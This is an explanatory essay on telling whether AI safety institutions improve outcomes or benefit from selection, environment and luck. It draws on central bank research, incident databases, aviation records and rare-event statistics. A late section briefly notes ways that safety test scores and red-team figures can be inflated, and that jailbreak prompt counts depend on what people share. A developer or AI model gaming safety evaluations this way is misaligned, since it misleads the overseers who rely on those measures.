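# How to judge whether AI safety institutions cause good outcomes or benefit from favourable conditions

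## Design, environment and luck as explanations of a good safety record

AI safety institutions are the teams, rules and public bodies meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Most are only a few years old, and governments and companies are already deciding which to copy, fund, strengthen or close. The most readily available evidence is usually the safety record, which is the number of serious accidents that happened while the institution was in place.

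Suppose an AI company sets up a safety team that reviews every model before release, and over the next three years no release causes a serious accident. The team may be well designed, so that its reviews blocked or fixed releases that would otherwise have done harm. The company may have had easy conditions, such as models too weak to do much damage, no close rival, and few people trying to misuse its products. It may also have been lucky, and all three explanations could be true at once.

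An institution's design means the features someone could choose, such as its powers, independence, staffing, procedures and reporting lines. Its environment means the conditions that come with its place and time, such as the technology, competition, politics, money, public attention and the behaviour of others. Luck is the difference between an institution's actual record and the average record the same design would produce in the same environment. This difference can be large when accidents are rare. A company with a one-in-ten risk of a serious accident each year still has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of going three years without one.

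Whether something counts as design or environment depends on who is choosing. A board can decide whether its safety team has a veto over releases, so the veto is part of the design for the board. The head of the team may have to take the board's decision as given, in which case it is part of the environment.

### The kinds of AI safety institution

Company safety teams test models, build safeguards and advise on releases, and the firm whose products they examine pays their salaries. Many large developers also publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. It found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

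AI safety institutions outside the companies include government institutes and regulators. The best-known government institute is the UK AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site from around 2024, lists similar bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada and Singapore and says they have three main jobs: evaluating AI systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. These institutes have often depended on developers for access to models, whereas regulators can compel developers to cooperate. The European Union's AI Office, for instance, has legal powers to request information from model providers and impose sanctions.

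Comparing these bodies is hard because they differ in their surroundings as well as their design. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories. He ordered them by "capability asymmetry", meaning how far the AI system's abilities exceed the overseer's ability to evaluate it. He rated the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices "strong" for accountability. But most of those devices are narrow systems that the agency's reviewers can still assess, whereas the voluntary commitments, the weakest design in the sample, cover the most capable systems. Rost acknowledges that he cannot tell from six cases whether oversight deteriorates because systems outgrow their overseers or because the institutions at the frontier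 are weaker for unrelated reasons. He also made all the ratings himself, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as measurements.

### The effect of an institution, and what a raw comparison measures

To say that an institution improved safety is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Let Y be the outcome of interest, say the number of serious incidents per million hours of AI agent operation. Write Y(1) for the outcome a company has with the institution and Y(0) for the outcome the same company would have over the same period without it. The effect of the institution is then

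Y(1) − Y(0).

Since Y counts incidents here, a negative number means the institution reduced harm. For a company that has the institution, Y(0) is the counterfactual, which nobody can observe because it did not occur. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, distinguishes two ways of dealing with this. Researchers can compare actual cases, or they can argue about what would have happened in a case without the supposed cause.

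The obvious comparison sets companies that have the institution against companies that do not. Let D = 1 mark the companies with it and D = 0 those without, and let E[ ] stand for an average. The raw gap between the two groups is E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]. Subtracting and adding the same unobserved quantity, the average that the companies with the institution would have had without it, splits the gap into two parts:

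E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] = { E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1] } + { E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] }

The raw gap between the groups equals the institution's true effect on those that have it, plus the gap that would have existed without it. The second part comes from selection, which means that institutions arise in, or attract, places and firms that already differ in safety.

The invented figures below show how much selection can obscure the effect of a safety team. In every row, an observer sees 2 incidents at companies with a safety team and 5 at companies without one.

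| What is really going on | With a team | The same companies, had they no team (unobservable) | Companies without a team | Raw gap | True effect | Difference that would have existed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams help, and careful companies set them up | 2 | 4 | 5 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Teams do nothing, and careful companies set them up | 2 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Teams help a great deal, and risky companies set them up | 2 | 8 | 5 | −3 | −6 | +3 |

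Selection can therefore make an institution look better or worse than it is. Careful companies may be more likely to have safety teams, which would make the teams look more effective than they are. But companies and governments also create safety bodies in response to danger, and a body that halves a very high accident rate may still leave it higher than the rate elsewhere. The formula also describes only averages, and in a comparison of five or six companies, the observed gap can differ greatly from the average by chance.

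### Institutions as products of their conditions

Selection matters because institutions do not appear at random, and political scientists and economists have argued for decades about how much institutions themselves explain. Przeworski (2004), in *Institutions Matter?*, starts from two propositions that students of institutions commonly hold together: that institutions shape outcomes, and that institutions are "endogenous", meaning that their form and functioning depend on the conditions in which they emerge and survive. Przeworski argues that the more one attributes to the conditions, the less is left for the institutions to explain. If the only institutions that can survive under given conditions are those that keep the powerful in power, then the institutions merely pass on the effect of the conditions, and replacing one with another is not a real option.

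The companion paper *The Last Instance* describes a basketball game with fair rules and an impartial referee, in which one team is seven feet tall and the other barely five. The players' height determines the result. Someone could propose lowering one basket, but the tall players will refuse if they set the rules. Reforms may also go wrong when someone copies the form of an institution into a place that lacks the conditions that support it. For example, where judges earn little, making them independent of politicians to reduce corruption can just make bribery cheaper, because a briber no longer has to pay off the politicians as well.

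An institution can also look effective because it survives only in good conditions. Przeworski gives a hypothetical example in which democracies collapse in economic crises while dictatorships survive them. Democracies would then show better growth figures even if they did nothing for growth, because the bad years would all fall under dictatorship. Similarly, if companies dissolve their safety teams when competition gets fierce, the teams could look effective because they existed only in calm years.

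Przeworski lists several ways for a comparison of institutions to go wrong. One, "baseline difference", is the selection term in the formula above. The institution may also affect the places that have it differently from how it would affect the places that lack it, so that a true finding about careful companies doesn't apply to careless ones. It may be impossible to change only the institution, since the executive who creates a safety team may also slow the release schedule in the same month. There may be no similar case to compare with. Cases may also influence each other. If a laboratory publishes its safety methods and its rivals adopt them, the rivals' records no longer show what happens without the laboratory's safety team.

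In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) made a related argument against the claim that good political institutions make countries rich. They argued that popular indices of institutional quality, such as ratings of the risk that a government will seize private property, largely record what rulers have recently done. A dictator who chooses to leave property alone can therefore score well even if no rule constrains him. They also argued that education is a more basic source of growth than political institutions, and that poor countries, such as South Korea, often escape poverty through good policies under dictators and improve their institutions afterwards. The measurement problem also applies to safety. If an expert rates a safety team as strong partly because nothing has gone wrong, the rating cannot explain the team's good record.

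Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, whose work Przeworski discusses at length, defend the view that institutions matter by pointing to a "reversal of fortune" among former European colonies. The places that were richer in 1500, judging by urbanisation and population density, tend to be poorer now. A condition that stays fixed, such as climate, cannot by itself turn a rich place into a poor one. On their account, colonists built institutions for extracting wealth where there was wealth to extract, and those institutions later blocked industry. *Unbundling Institutions* extends the argument with instrumental variables, a technique that relies on differences in institutions that come from an outside source, here colonial history. It finds that institutions that protect property from seizure have a large effect on long-run growth, while those that enforce private contracts matter much less, perhaps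 because people can rewrite a deal to get round a weak court but have little defence against seizure.

Przeworski doubts that the reversal was as general as its proponents claim, and he notes that in their own account natural conditions determined which institutions the colonists built. Banerjee and Duflo (2014), in *Under the Thumb of History?*, reviewed the wider dispute between scholars who see institutions as products of historical logic and those who give a large role to accidents, leaders and decisions. They concluded that there is not enough data to decide between the two views.

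We can judge a safety institution without settling much of this dispute. It is enough to show that Y(1) differs from Y(0), even if a safety team is not the deepest cause of a company's good record. A cautious founder may be the reason a team exists, but the team may still catch faults the founder would have missed. Even Przeworski rejects the search for a "primary" cause and thinks researchers can at best identify how institutions and conditions affect each other. He advises estimating the effect under different assumptions about the bias and checking whether the results agree. If they disagree, he thinks nothing more can be done.

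### Independent central banks and low inflation

The longest-running test of these ideas concerns central banks. A central bank is independent when politicians cannot direct its day-to-day decisions on interest rates and money. The theory is that politicians are tempted to let inflation rise for a short boom, and that an independent bank can resist. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen industrial countries and found higher and more variable inflation where politicians controlled the central bank. They found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Their scatterplot, which covers 1955 to 1988, went into textbooks. The caption in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence* presents the relationship as causal, saying that more independent banks "tend to produce" lower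 inflation.

Posen thought selection explained the link between central bank independence and low inflation. In *Why Central Bank Independence does not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) he called the causal link "illusory". In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) he argued that bringing inflation down causes job losses, which independence does not seem to reduce, so somebody always has a reason to attack an anti-inflationary bank. An independent bank therefore lasts only if a powerful group defends it. The most likely defender is the financial sector, which dislikes inflation and has the organisation and expertise to lobby. Countries with a strong anti-inflation lobby therefore end up with both independent central banks and low inflation.

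To test this, he built an index of effective financial opposition to inflation. A country scores one point if its banks may combine different kinds of financial business (which gives them common interests), up to one point if someone other than the central bank supervises them, and one point if it is a federal state. He then subtracted the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belong to different parties, reasoning that a fragmented legislature favours local interests over national ones. He averaged the data by decade for seventeen industrial countries from 1950 to 1989, which gave 68 observations.

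An increase of one standard deviation in Posen's index of financial opposition to inflation went with a rise of nearly two-thirds of a standard deviation in central banks' legal independence, and with inflation 1.3 percentage points a year lower. When Posen put opposition and independence into the same regression, only opposition was still associated with inflation. The pattern was similar but weaker in a wider sample of 32 countries, where independence again never had a significant effect in the expected direction.

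This weakens the simple story, though it is less decisive than it looks. The 68 observations come from seventeen countries and amount to far fewer than 68 independent tests, because a country in the 1970s is much like the same country in the 1960s. The independence index scores the law, which is a rough guide to practice, and a regression can easily understate the effect of a roughly measured cause when it includes a better measured one. Some of what Posen counted as environment is also arguably design. His opposition index includes whether the central bank supervises commercial banks, which is a choice about the central bank's own design, and this component was among the strongest predictors of inflation. Posen also did not claim that independence is useless, since on his account the will to fight inflation and the legal means to do it achieve price stability only together.

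Fischer (1995), in *The Unending Search for Monetary Salvation*, accepted that inflation-averse countries may be the ones that create independent central banks. He argued that anyone who wants lower inflation should still support independence, unless laws are totally irrelevant to performance. This answers the claim that independence has no effect, but it leaves open how large the effect is and whether it would appear in a country where no group is ready to defend the bank.

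Later work did not settle the argument. Cargill (1996), in *The Statistical Relationship Between Inflation and Independence of the Central Bank*, judged the association statistically fragile and cited the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve as counterexamples. Researchers have nonetheless found the correlation dozens of times. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* accepts this but objects that the studies measure legal independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* raises the possibility that the studies identified only the proximate cause of low inflation, not the ultimate one.

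Other researchers examined the design's features separately. In a later speech, *When central banks buy bonds*, Posen reported that all the predictive power came from two legal features: whether the government can fire the governor without cause, and whether it can force the bank to buy its bonds. An index that mixes these with many other features will understate the effect of these two and overstate the effect of the others.

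According to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, central bank independence explains much more of the fall in inflation since the 1980s in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones. No central bank in the article's table had strong independence in the 1980s, but 28 did by 2003. This rapid spread makes it harder to judge what would have happened without the reform, because few countries without it are left for comparison.

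### Designs that work only in some environments

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) is the fullest attempt to explain the uneven results of central bank independence. Its explanation depends on why a country had bad monetary policy to begin with. If voters, courts and legislatures already hold politicians in check, policy tends to be decent and a reform has little left to fix. British inflation, for example, was already low when the Bank of England became independent in 1998. Politicians who face no such checks can ignore the reform. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more autonomy in 1995 and made controlling inflation its sole objective, but the law did little to restrain the government's monetary policy afterwards. Independence should therefore help most in countries between these extremes, where politicians are free enough to make bad policy but too constrained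 to override the bank at will.

The data from Acemoglu and colleagues broadly fit this prediction. Inflation fell with central bank independence in countries with intermediate constraints on the executive, and the reform seemed to have no effect where constraints were strongest. The contrast with countries where constraints were weakest is less certain, because the statistics could not rule out an effect as large as in the intermediate group. Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that governments choose when to reform, often as part of a wider programme against inflation, and that in several countries inflation began to fall before the central bank gained its independence.

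They also found some evidence of a side effect, which they call the seesaw. Where independence did lower inflation, government spending tended to rise, as though politicians who had lost one way of rewarding supporters had turned to another. In Colombia, which made its central bank independent in 1991, spending rose while inflation fell. An evaluator who looked only at inflation would have missed part of the reform's effect. A safety team with a veto over public releases could have a similar effect if its company responded by running riskier systems internally, where the veto did not apply.

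The central bank dispute makes more sense once we allow that a design's effect can vary with its environment. Some designs may reduce harm everywhere, or nearly everywhere. Others have no effect anywhere, and any good record they have comes from selection or luck. A third kind reduces harm only in some environments, and it causes most of the confusion because people mistake it for one of the other two. People who see such a design succeed under favourable conditions conclude that it works and recommend it to everyone, while people who see a copy fail elsewhere conclude that it never worked and that the original was lucky. Averages do not help much. If a reform cuts inflation by six points in a third of countries and changes nothing in the rest, the average cut is two points, even though no country had a cut of that size.

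*Do Defective Institutions Explain the Gap* (The American Interest, 2006), on the divergence between the United States and Latin America, draws the general lesson that very different formal institutions can work, while even the best fail without support from the society around them. Przeworski (2025), in *Institutions, development, and causality*, likewise holds that which institutions matter may differ from one context to another. But "it depends on the context" can excuse any failure after the fact, so the claim is useful only if its proponents say in advance which conditions the design needs. Posen did this, as did Acemoglu and colleagues, so others can test their claims.

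The same demand is reasonable for AI safety institutions. It is also reasonable for the "high reliability organisations" that people often hold up as models for them, which are said to run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. A government institute that tests models by agreement with their developers may do useful work while the developers want to cooperate. Supporters who want others to copy it would have to say what happens when a developer facing a close competitor refuses access, and whether the institute would then need a regulator's power to compel access.

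## Measuring safety when serious accidents are rare

Comparing an institution's record with its counterfactual assumes that harm has been measured correctly, which is often untrue for AI. Much of the public evidence is counts of reported incidents, which can rise or fall while safety stays the same.

### Rate, exposure and reporting

Let C be the number of incidents reported in a year. On average,

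C = r × E × q

where r is the true rate of harm (say, harmful events per million hours of AI agent operation), E is exposure, the amount of activity in which an accident could happen (here, millions of hours), and q is the share of harmful events that someone notices and reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate the same three factors and warn that a rising count does not reveal which of them is growing.

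An institution can change the rate of harmful events, the amount of use, or the share of events reported. Suppose AI agents cause 10 harmful events per million hours and run for one million hours in a year, and only a fifth of the events are reported to a database. The database receives 2 reports. The next year, a new safety institute halves the rate to 5, use doubles to two million hours, and the institute's monitoring raises the reported share to four fifths. The database now receives 8 reports, four times as many, although the number of harmful events is still 10 and the rate per hour has halved. A company that punished staff for raising problems could reduce reports without improving safety.

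Aviation is an extreme example of reports of safety problems increasing without a matching rise in danger. American pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. *Assessing the Health of Aviation Safety Reporting in Bizav*, an article from the Air Charter Safety Foundation, puts the number of reports at about 100 in the first year, 1976, and 108,000 in 2019. According to *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a review of research for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from around 1997, the risk of dying on a randomly chosen American domestic jet flight fell from one in two million in 1967–1976 to one in seven million over the next two decades.

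The same doubt applies to the steep rise in AI incidents. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) took monthly counts from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which averaged about 20 in 2018, passed 500 by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. They treat this as a rapid escalation of risk alongside wider deployment, and their worst case has more than 2,500 incidents a month by 2030. But AI use and press interest in AI grew enormously over these years, so their projection of reported incidents could be a poor guide to future harm.

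Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how a supervisor's handling of reports affects which reports it receives later. When the supervisor dealt with the highest-priority reports first, experts' reports got more attention and ordinary users had less reason to send theirs. This result depends on a feedback effect they built into the model, but it is plausible that people stop reporting problems when nobody acts on them. If so, a supervisor partly shapes the data others use to judge it.

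Dividing by exposure removes one of the three factors, but someone has to measure the exposure. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the number of stars (public bookmarks) that users had given eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. Between February and September 2025 there were 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in their data. After adjusting for exposure, the risk was close to its long-run average, because the number of stars had also grown. They leave open whether the danger had eased or the star count had simply grown faster than the number of incidents.

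### Checking a public database against mandatory reports

California's rules on autonomous vehicles offer a rare chance to compare a public incident database with better data. Companies that test these vehicles on public roads must report collisions within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these filings with the AI Incident Database, which is crowdsourced from media reports. The database contained 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, described in 565 reports. More than half of the 128 months had no recorded incidents, and the average report came 170 days after the event.

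The two records overlap from January 2019. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Because press coverage takes time, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months relative to the other. The highest correlation, at a two-month shift, was 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

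They then used the level and trend of each record to sort every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". The phases from the two records matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062.

Some of this mismatch is unsurprising, because the filings cover collisions in one state and the database covers newsworthy events anywhere. But anyone who used the database to judge the effect of a safety decision could have reached a badly wrong conclusion. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the state filings fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Incidents in the database, however, rose slightly over the following six months, which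 Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage.

Even the mandatory record is easy to misread. Cruise's collisions disappeared because its cars stopped driving, which reduced E to almost zero. The drop in collisions does not show that the cars had become safer per mile, and an evaluator could not judge that until they were driving again.

Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage figures to calculate an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024. The database had 39 incidents over 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was flat and the rate drifted downwards, which they take to suggest that more driving, rather than more dangerous driving, explains the incidents. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. A drift at least this large would appear about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant (p = 0.274), and the rate includes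 some incidents from outside California but only miles driven inside it.

Two separately compiled lists of incidents can also help estimate q. If half the incidents in the first list also appear in the second, the second probably contains about half of all incidents. The estimate will be too high if both lists over-represent the same dramatic events, as official and press records are likely to do.

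*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harmful events involving AI, because even perfectly designed policies cannot prevent all of them. Such a system would be much more useful for judging institutions if developers also had to report how much people use their models, as vehicle companies in California report miles driven. Reported incidents would probably jump in the system's first years, and critics could mistake the jump for a failure of the policy.

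### A before-and-after test of seventeen events

Abraham and colleagues also tested whether particular events changed the number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the database. They chose 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. For each, they compared the average level of incidents in the six months before the event with the average in the six months after.

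If no event had any effect, 17 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have a 58% chance of producing at least one significant result. Abraham and colleagues therefore corrected their p-values for the number of tests. None of the 17 effects was significant after the correction, and the seven they tabulated all had a corrected p-value of 0.705.

The uncorrected changes in incidents went in the expected direction no more often than chance would predict. Of the eight events that should have reduced incidents, three came before a fall and four before a rise. Of the nine that should have increased them, three came before a rise and four before a fall. Incidents fell by 1.17 standard deviations after the US road safety regulator issued its first policy on autonomous vehicles in September 2016, and rose by 1.97 after it issued the second a year later, so a careless evaluator might praise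 the first policy and blame the second.

The test had little chance of detecting even a very effective rule, so none of this shows that the regulations failed. The database has about 0.6 incidents a month, or about four in a six-month window. A rule that halved the danger would typically reduce four incidents to two. But if the rule did nothing, six incidents would still split between the two windows at least that unevenly 69% of the time. The test also relied on the same media-based counts that had turned out to be almost unrelated to the collisions in the state's filings.

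Some of the events were also too close together to separate. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, and Uber suspended testing the same month. The two events have the same estimated effect, a fall of 0.68 standard deviations, because the same months come before and after both. Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies react to deaths so quickly that the six-month window contains both the shock and the response. This is possible, but a test with so few incidents would probably have found nothing anyway.

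A similar analysis of deepfakes did produce a significant result. Measured risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations (corrected p = 0.002) after TikTok introduced a policy against deepfakes in August 2020. However, "risk" meant the gap between the number of incidents observed and the number a model predicted from tool availability, media attention and the passage of time. Actual incidents averaged 0.2 a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month from then until February 2022. Measured risk seems to have fallen more because the predicted number rose than because deepfake incidents became less frequent.

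### What a clean record rules out

There may have been no accidents of the most serious kind. If such accidents happen independently at a constant average rate of r a year, the probability of having none in n years is e^(−rn). We can treat a rate as implausibly high if this probability is less than 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so after n years without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the annual rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

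Ten accident-free years are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3 accidents a year, or three a decade. Three accident-free years are compatible with an accident every year. It would take 300 accident-free years to show with the same confidence that accidents happen less than once a century. Thirty organisations with ten accident-free years each could supply those 300 years, but only if their risks were similar and independent. There are few leading AI developers, they use similar methods, and their systems change so quickly that an accident-free year with one generation of models may be weak evidence about the safety of the next.

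Telling two institutions apart is harder still. Suppose one design allows an accident every ten years on average (0.10 a year) and another every twenty (0.05 a year). The probability of ten years without an accident is e^(−1) = 0.37 under the first design and e^(−0.5) = 0.61 under the second, so an accident-free decade favours the safer design by only about 1.65 to 1. Someone who initially thought an institution was equally likely to have either design should, after such a decade, be only 62% confident that it has the safer one.

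| Clean years | Probability at 0.10 accidents a year | Probability at 0.05 accidents a year | How strongly the record favours the safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 1.65 to 1 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 20 to 1 |

A single accident is not very informative either. The probability of exactly one in ten years is 0.37 at the higher rate and 0.30 at the lower, so one accident is only 1.2 times as likely under the riskier design. Closing an institution on this evidence alone would be a mistake, unless the details of the accident revealed something that the count does not.

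Airlines have far more exposure than any AI developer has had, and their accident records still do not separate one large American carrier from another. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang studied the country's long-established national airlines from 1987 to 1996. These airlines made 44.7 million domestic flights, and passengers died in 15 accidents. Barnett and Wang measured the probability that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed:

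Q = V / N

N is the number of flights, and V is the sum of the proportions of passengers killed on each one. A crash that kills every passenger adds 1 to V, and a crash that kills a fifth adds 0.2.

USAir had the worst record, with a risk of one in 2.5 million, about five times that of the other airlines combined. Barnett and Wang calculated that if every airline were equally safe and accidents fell on them in proportion to their flights, the unluckiest airline would have as large a share of V as USAir about 11% of the time. In the previous decade, USAir's risk had been about a fifth of the others'.

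Safety grades can hide this uncertainty. The Air Travelers Association, a consumer group, scored airlines by subtracting 10,000 × (fatal accidents ÷ thousands of departures) from 100. Barnett and Wang imagine two small airlines with 200,000 departures each. The airline with no fatal accidents scores 100 and gets an A, while the other has one accident that kills one passenger, so it scores 50 and gets an F. Rankings have the same weakness. The FAA review ranked eight major airlines over three overlapping ten-year periods, and each airline that came first in one period was in the bottom half in the other two.

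Accident records can reveal large differences in safety between groups of airlines that make many flights. The studies the FAA reviewed found lower accident rates at airlines based in developed countries than at those based in less developed ones, and lower rates at major American airlines than at small regional carriers. But accident records are little help in comparing a few organisations that are all fairly safe, and anyone who wants to rank the safety teams of leading AI developers faces roughly that problem.

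### Near misses, test results and other substitutes

Because serious accidents are rare, evaluators often count near misses and precursors, which are more common. A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. A precursor is an earlier failure in a chain that could lead to an accident, even if other defences remain. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) gives the example of an engine failing during take-off. A modern jet should survive this if the pilot reacts correctly, and studying flights that survived such failures can improve training.

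These events can teach an organisation a lot and still be a poor measure of its safety. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula that helps to explain why:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that a system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm, given the level of automation A. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. A count of near misses or precursors mostly tracks P(F), so it tracks expected loss only if the other two terms stay roughly constant. But many safety institutions exist to lower P(H | F, A) by catching failures before they do damage.

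Srivastava and Sah apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty software. They estimate that automatic halts and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, with the probability of failure still at 98%. These probabilities are guesses, and they derived the 98% by working backwards from a single disaster. Still, an evaluator who counted only software failures would have seen no benefit from these safeguards, even though they would have removed most of the expected loss.

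Barnett and Wang tested whether minor events predict deaths by comparing major American airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. Airlines with more minor events tended to have a slightly lower risk of death, the opposite of what we would expect if those events were a good warning. The correlations became more negative as the events became more serious: −0.10 for incidents, −0.21 for incidents and accidents together, −0.29 for non-fatal accidents, and −0.34 for serious non-fatal accidents.

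Accident and incident rates can also be a poor guide to trends in the risk of death. *World Aviation Safety Data* (Barnett, 1997) showed that accidents and incidents per 100,000 American domestic flights doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the risk of death per flight fell by two-thirds. The FAA review describes a 1988 study that found no relationship between airlines' incident rates and their accident rates, and a 1990 study in which near midair collisions were more common at busier airports but had no significant relationship with actual midair collisions.

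This is weaker evidence against using near misses to measure safety than it first appears. Barnett and Wang had already concluded that differences in death risk between the largest airlines could be due to chance. If those differences were mostly noise, even a perfect measure of safety would not have correlated with them. There were also few airlines to compare, so correlations of this size could easily have arisen by chance. Nobody has shown that these counts predict fatal accidents among similar airlines, but they still might. Voluntary reports are even harder to use this way, because their number also depends on how much staff trust the people who receive them.

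People also disagree about whether a near miss shows that the defences worked or that they almost failed. The political scientist Scott Sagan took the second view when he used near misses with American nuclear weapons to question a safety record with no accidental detonations. Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin, whom Schneier quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, found that people who regard a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger of later situations and make riskier decisions. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) raise a similar worry about airlines in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, since decades of research suggest that success often leads to complacency.

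Near-miss counts are also easy to manipulate. A team can lower its count by looking less carefully, or by classing a near miss as a routine fault. It may inflate the count if its funders treat many reports as a sign of diligence. Comparing AI laboratories by the incidents they disclosed in 2026 is difficult partly because a laboratory that investigates itself more thoroughly will have more to disclose.

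Test results are available before anything goes wrong. A safety team might find that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in a test. This is a good guide to real harm only if the test requests resemble those people actually make, the model behaves the same way outside the test, and the remaining 1% are not the most dangerous. A developer can improve the score without reducing harm by training the model on similar requests, or by running several tests and publishing the most flattering result. Outside evaluators can prevent some of this by keeping their test requests secret, but they still have to guess what real users will try.

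Another measure is the time that skilled testers need to defeat a model's safeguards. It reflects the real risk only if attackers have similar skills, tools and patience. It also captures little of what happens after the first success, because an attacker can publish a working method for others to reuse. More attackers also make a breach more likely. If testers have a 1% chance of success in each hour, they will need 100 hours on average, but a crowd that spends 1,000 hours in total at the same odds is almost certain to succeed. A company can inflate the figure by hiring weaker testers, withholding information from them, or fixing only the weaknesses they found last time.

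Counts of successful public attacks also depend on what people report. Cebrian and colleagues credit OpenAI's June 2023 update to ChatGPT with a fall in the number of "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to get round a model's safeguards. But their data are prompts that people shared in online communities, so the count would also fall if people began keeping the prompts that worked to themselves.

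### Catastrophes that leave no observers

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate risks from past frequencies will systematically underestimate catastrophes that would leave nobody to record them. Its examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. People can only look back on a past that allowed them to exist, so they will find no extinction in it whether the risk was high or low. If any accident would kill everyone, the probability of a clean record, given that somebody is alive to check, is 1 at both rates in the table above, so the record favours neither rate.

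Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this creates a bias like survivorship bias. Ordinary survivorship bias occurs when a researcher sees only the survivors but would have been there to do the research in any case. For example, a survey of today's independent trading firms would miss Knight Capital, which another firm bought after its disaster. The researcher can correct the survey by adding the firms that disappeared.

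With human extinction, by contrast, the researcher's own existence depended on the outcome. A simple objection to the shadow is that people know that they survived as well as that their record is clean, and survival was less likely if the risk was high. The probability of surviving ten years was 0.37 at the higher rate and 0.61 at the lower. Once survival counts as evidence, the record favours the lower rate by 1.65 to 1, as it would for any other accident, so no correction is needed.

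A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that in a universe with many inhabited planets, somebody would survive at either rate, so the existence of survivors is not evidence for either one. Whether your own survival is evidence then depends on how you should reason about being one observer among many, which philosophers dispute. The dispute matters most for long records, such as the geological history of asteroid impacts. Five years in which AI did not cause human extinction would favour the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1 if survival counts as evidence, and not at all otherwise.

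## What a few exceptional successes can and cannot show

One clean record is weak evidence about the institution behind it, so people who want to build a good institution often study several outstanding ones, list what these have in common, and recommend those features to others. Business writers do this with profitable companies, and the first researchers on high reliability organisations also chose their cases for their good records.

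Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Krakovsky (2004), in a profile for Stanford's business school, reports that Denrell once asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had looked at failures as well as successes. They said they hadn't, because they were interested in success.

### Mill's methods of agreement and difference

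John Stuart Mill described the logic behind such lists in *A System of Logic* (1843). In his method of agreement, a researcher collects cases in which something happened and looks for the one circumstance they share. If three regulators in different countries and industries have good records, and have only independent inspectors in common, the inspectors are the likely cause. In his method of difference, the researcher compares a case in which something happened with a case in which it did not, and looks for the one circumstance that differs.

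The method of agreement is very vulnerable to coincidence when there are few cases. Suppose a researcher records 40 unrelated features of each institution, none of which affects safety, and half of all institutions have any given feature. Three successful institutions will then have five features in common on average (40 × ½ × ½ × ½), and all five will look like causes of success. The method also fails if institutions succeed for different reasons, because it rules out any feature they don't all share, including the real causes.

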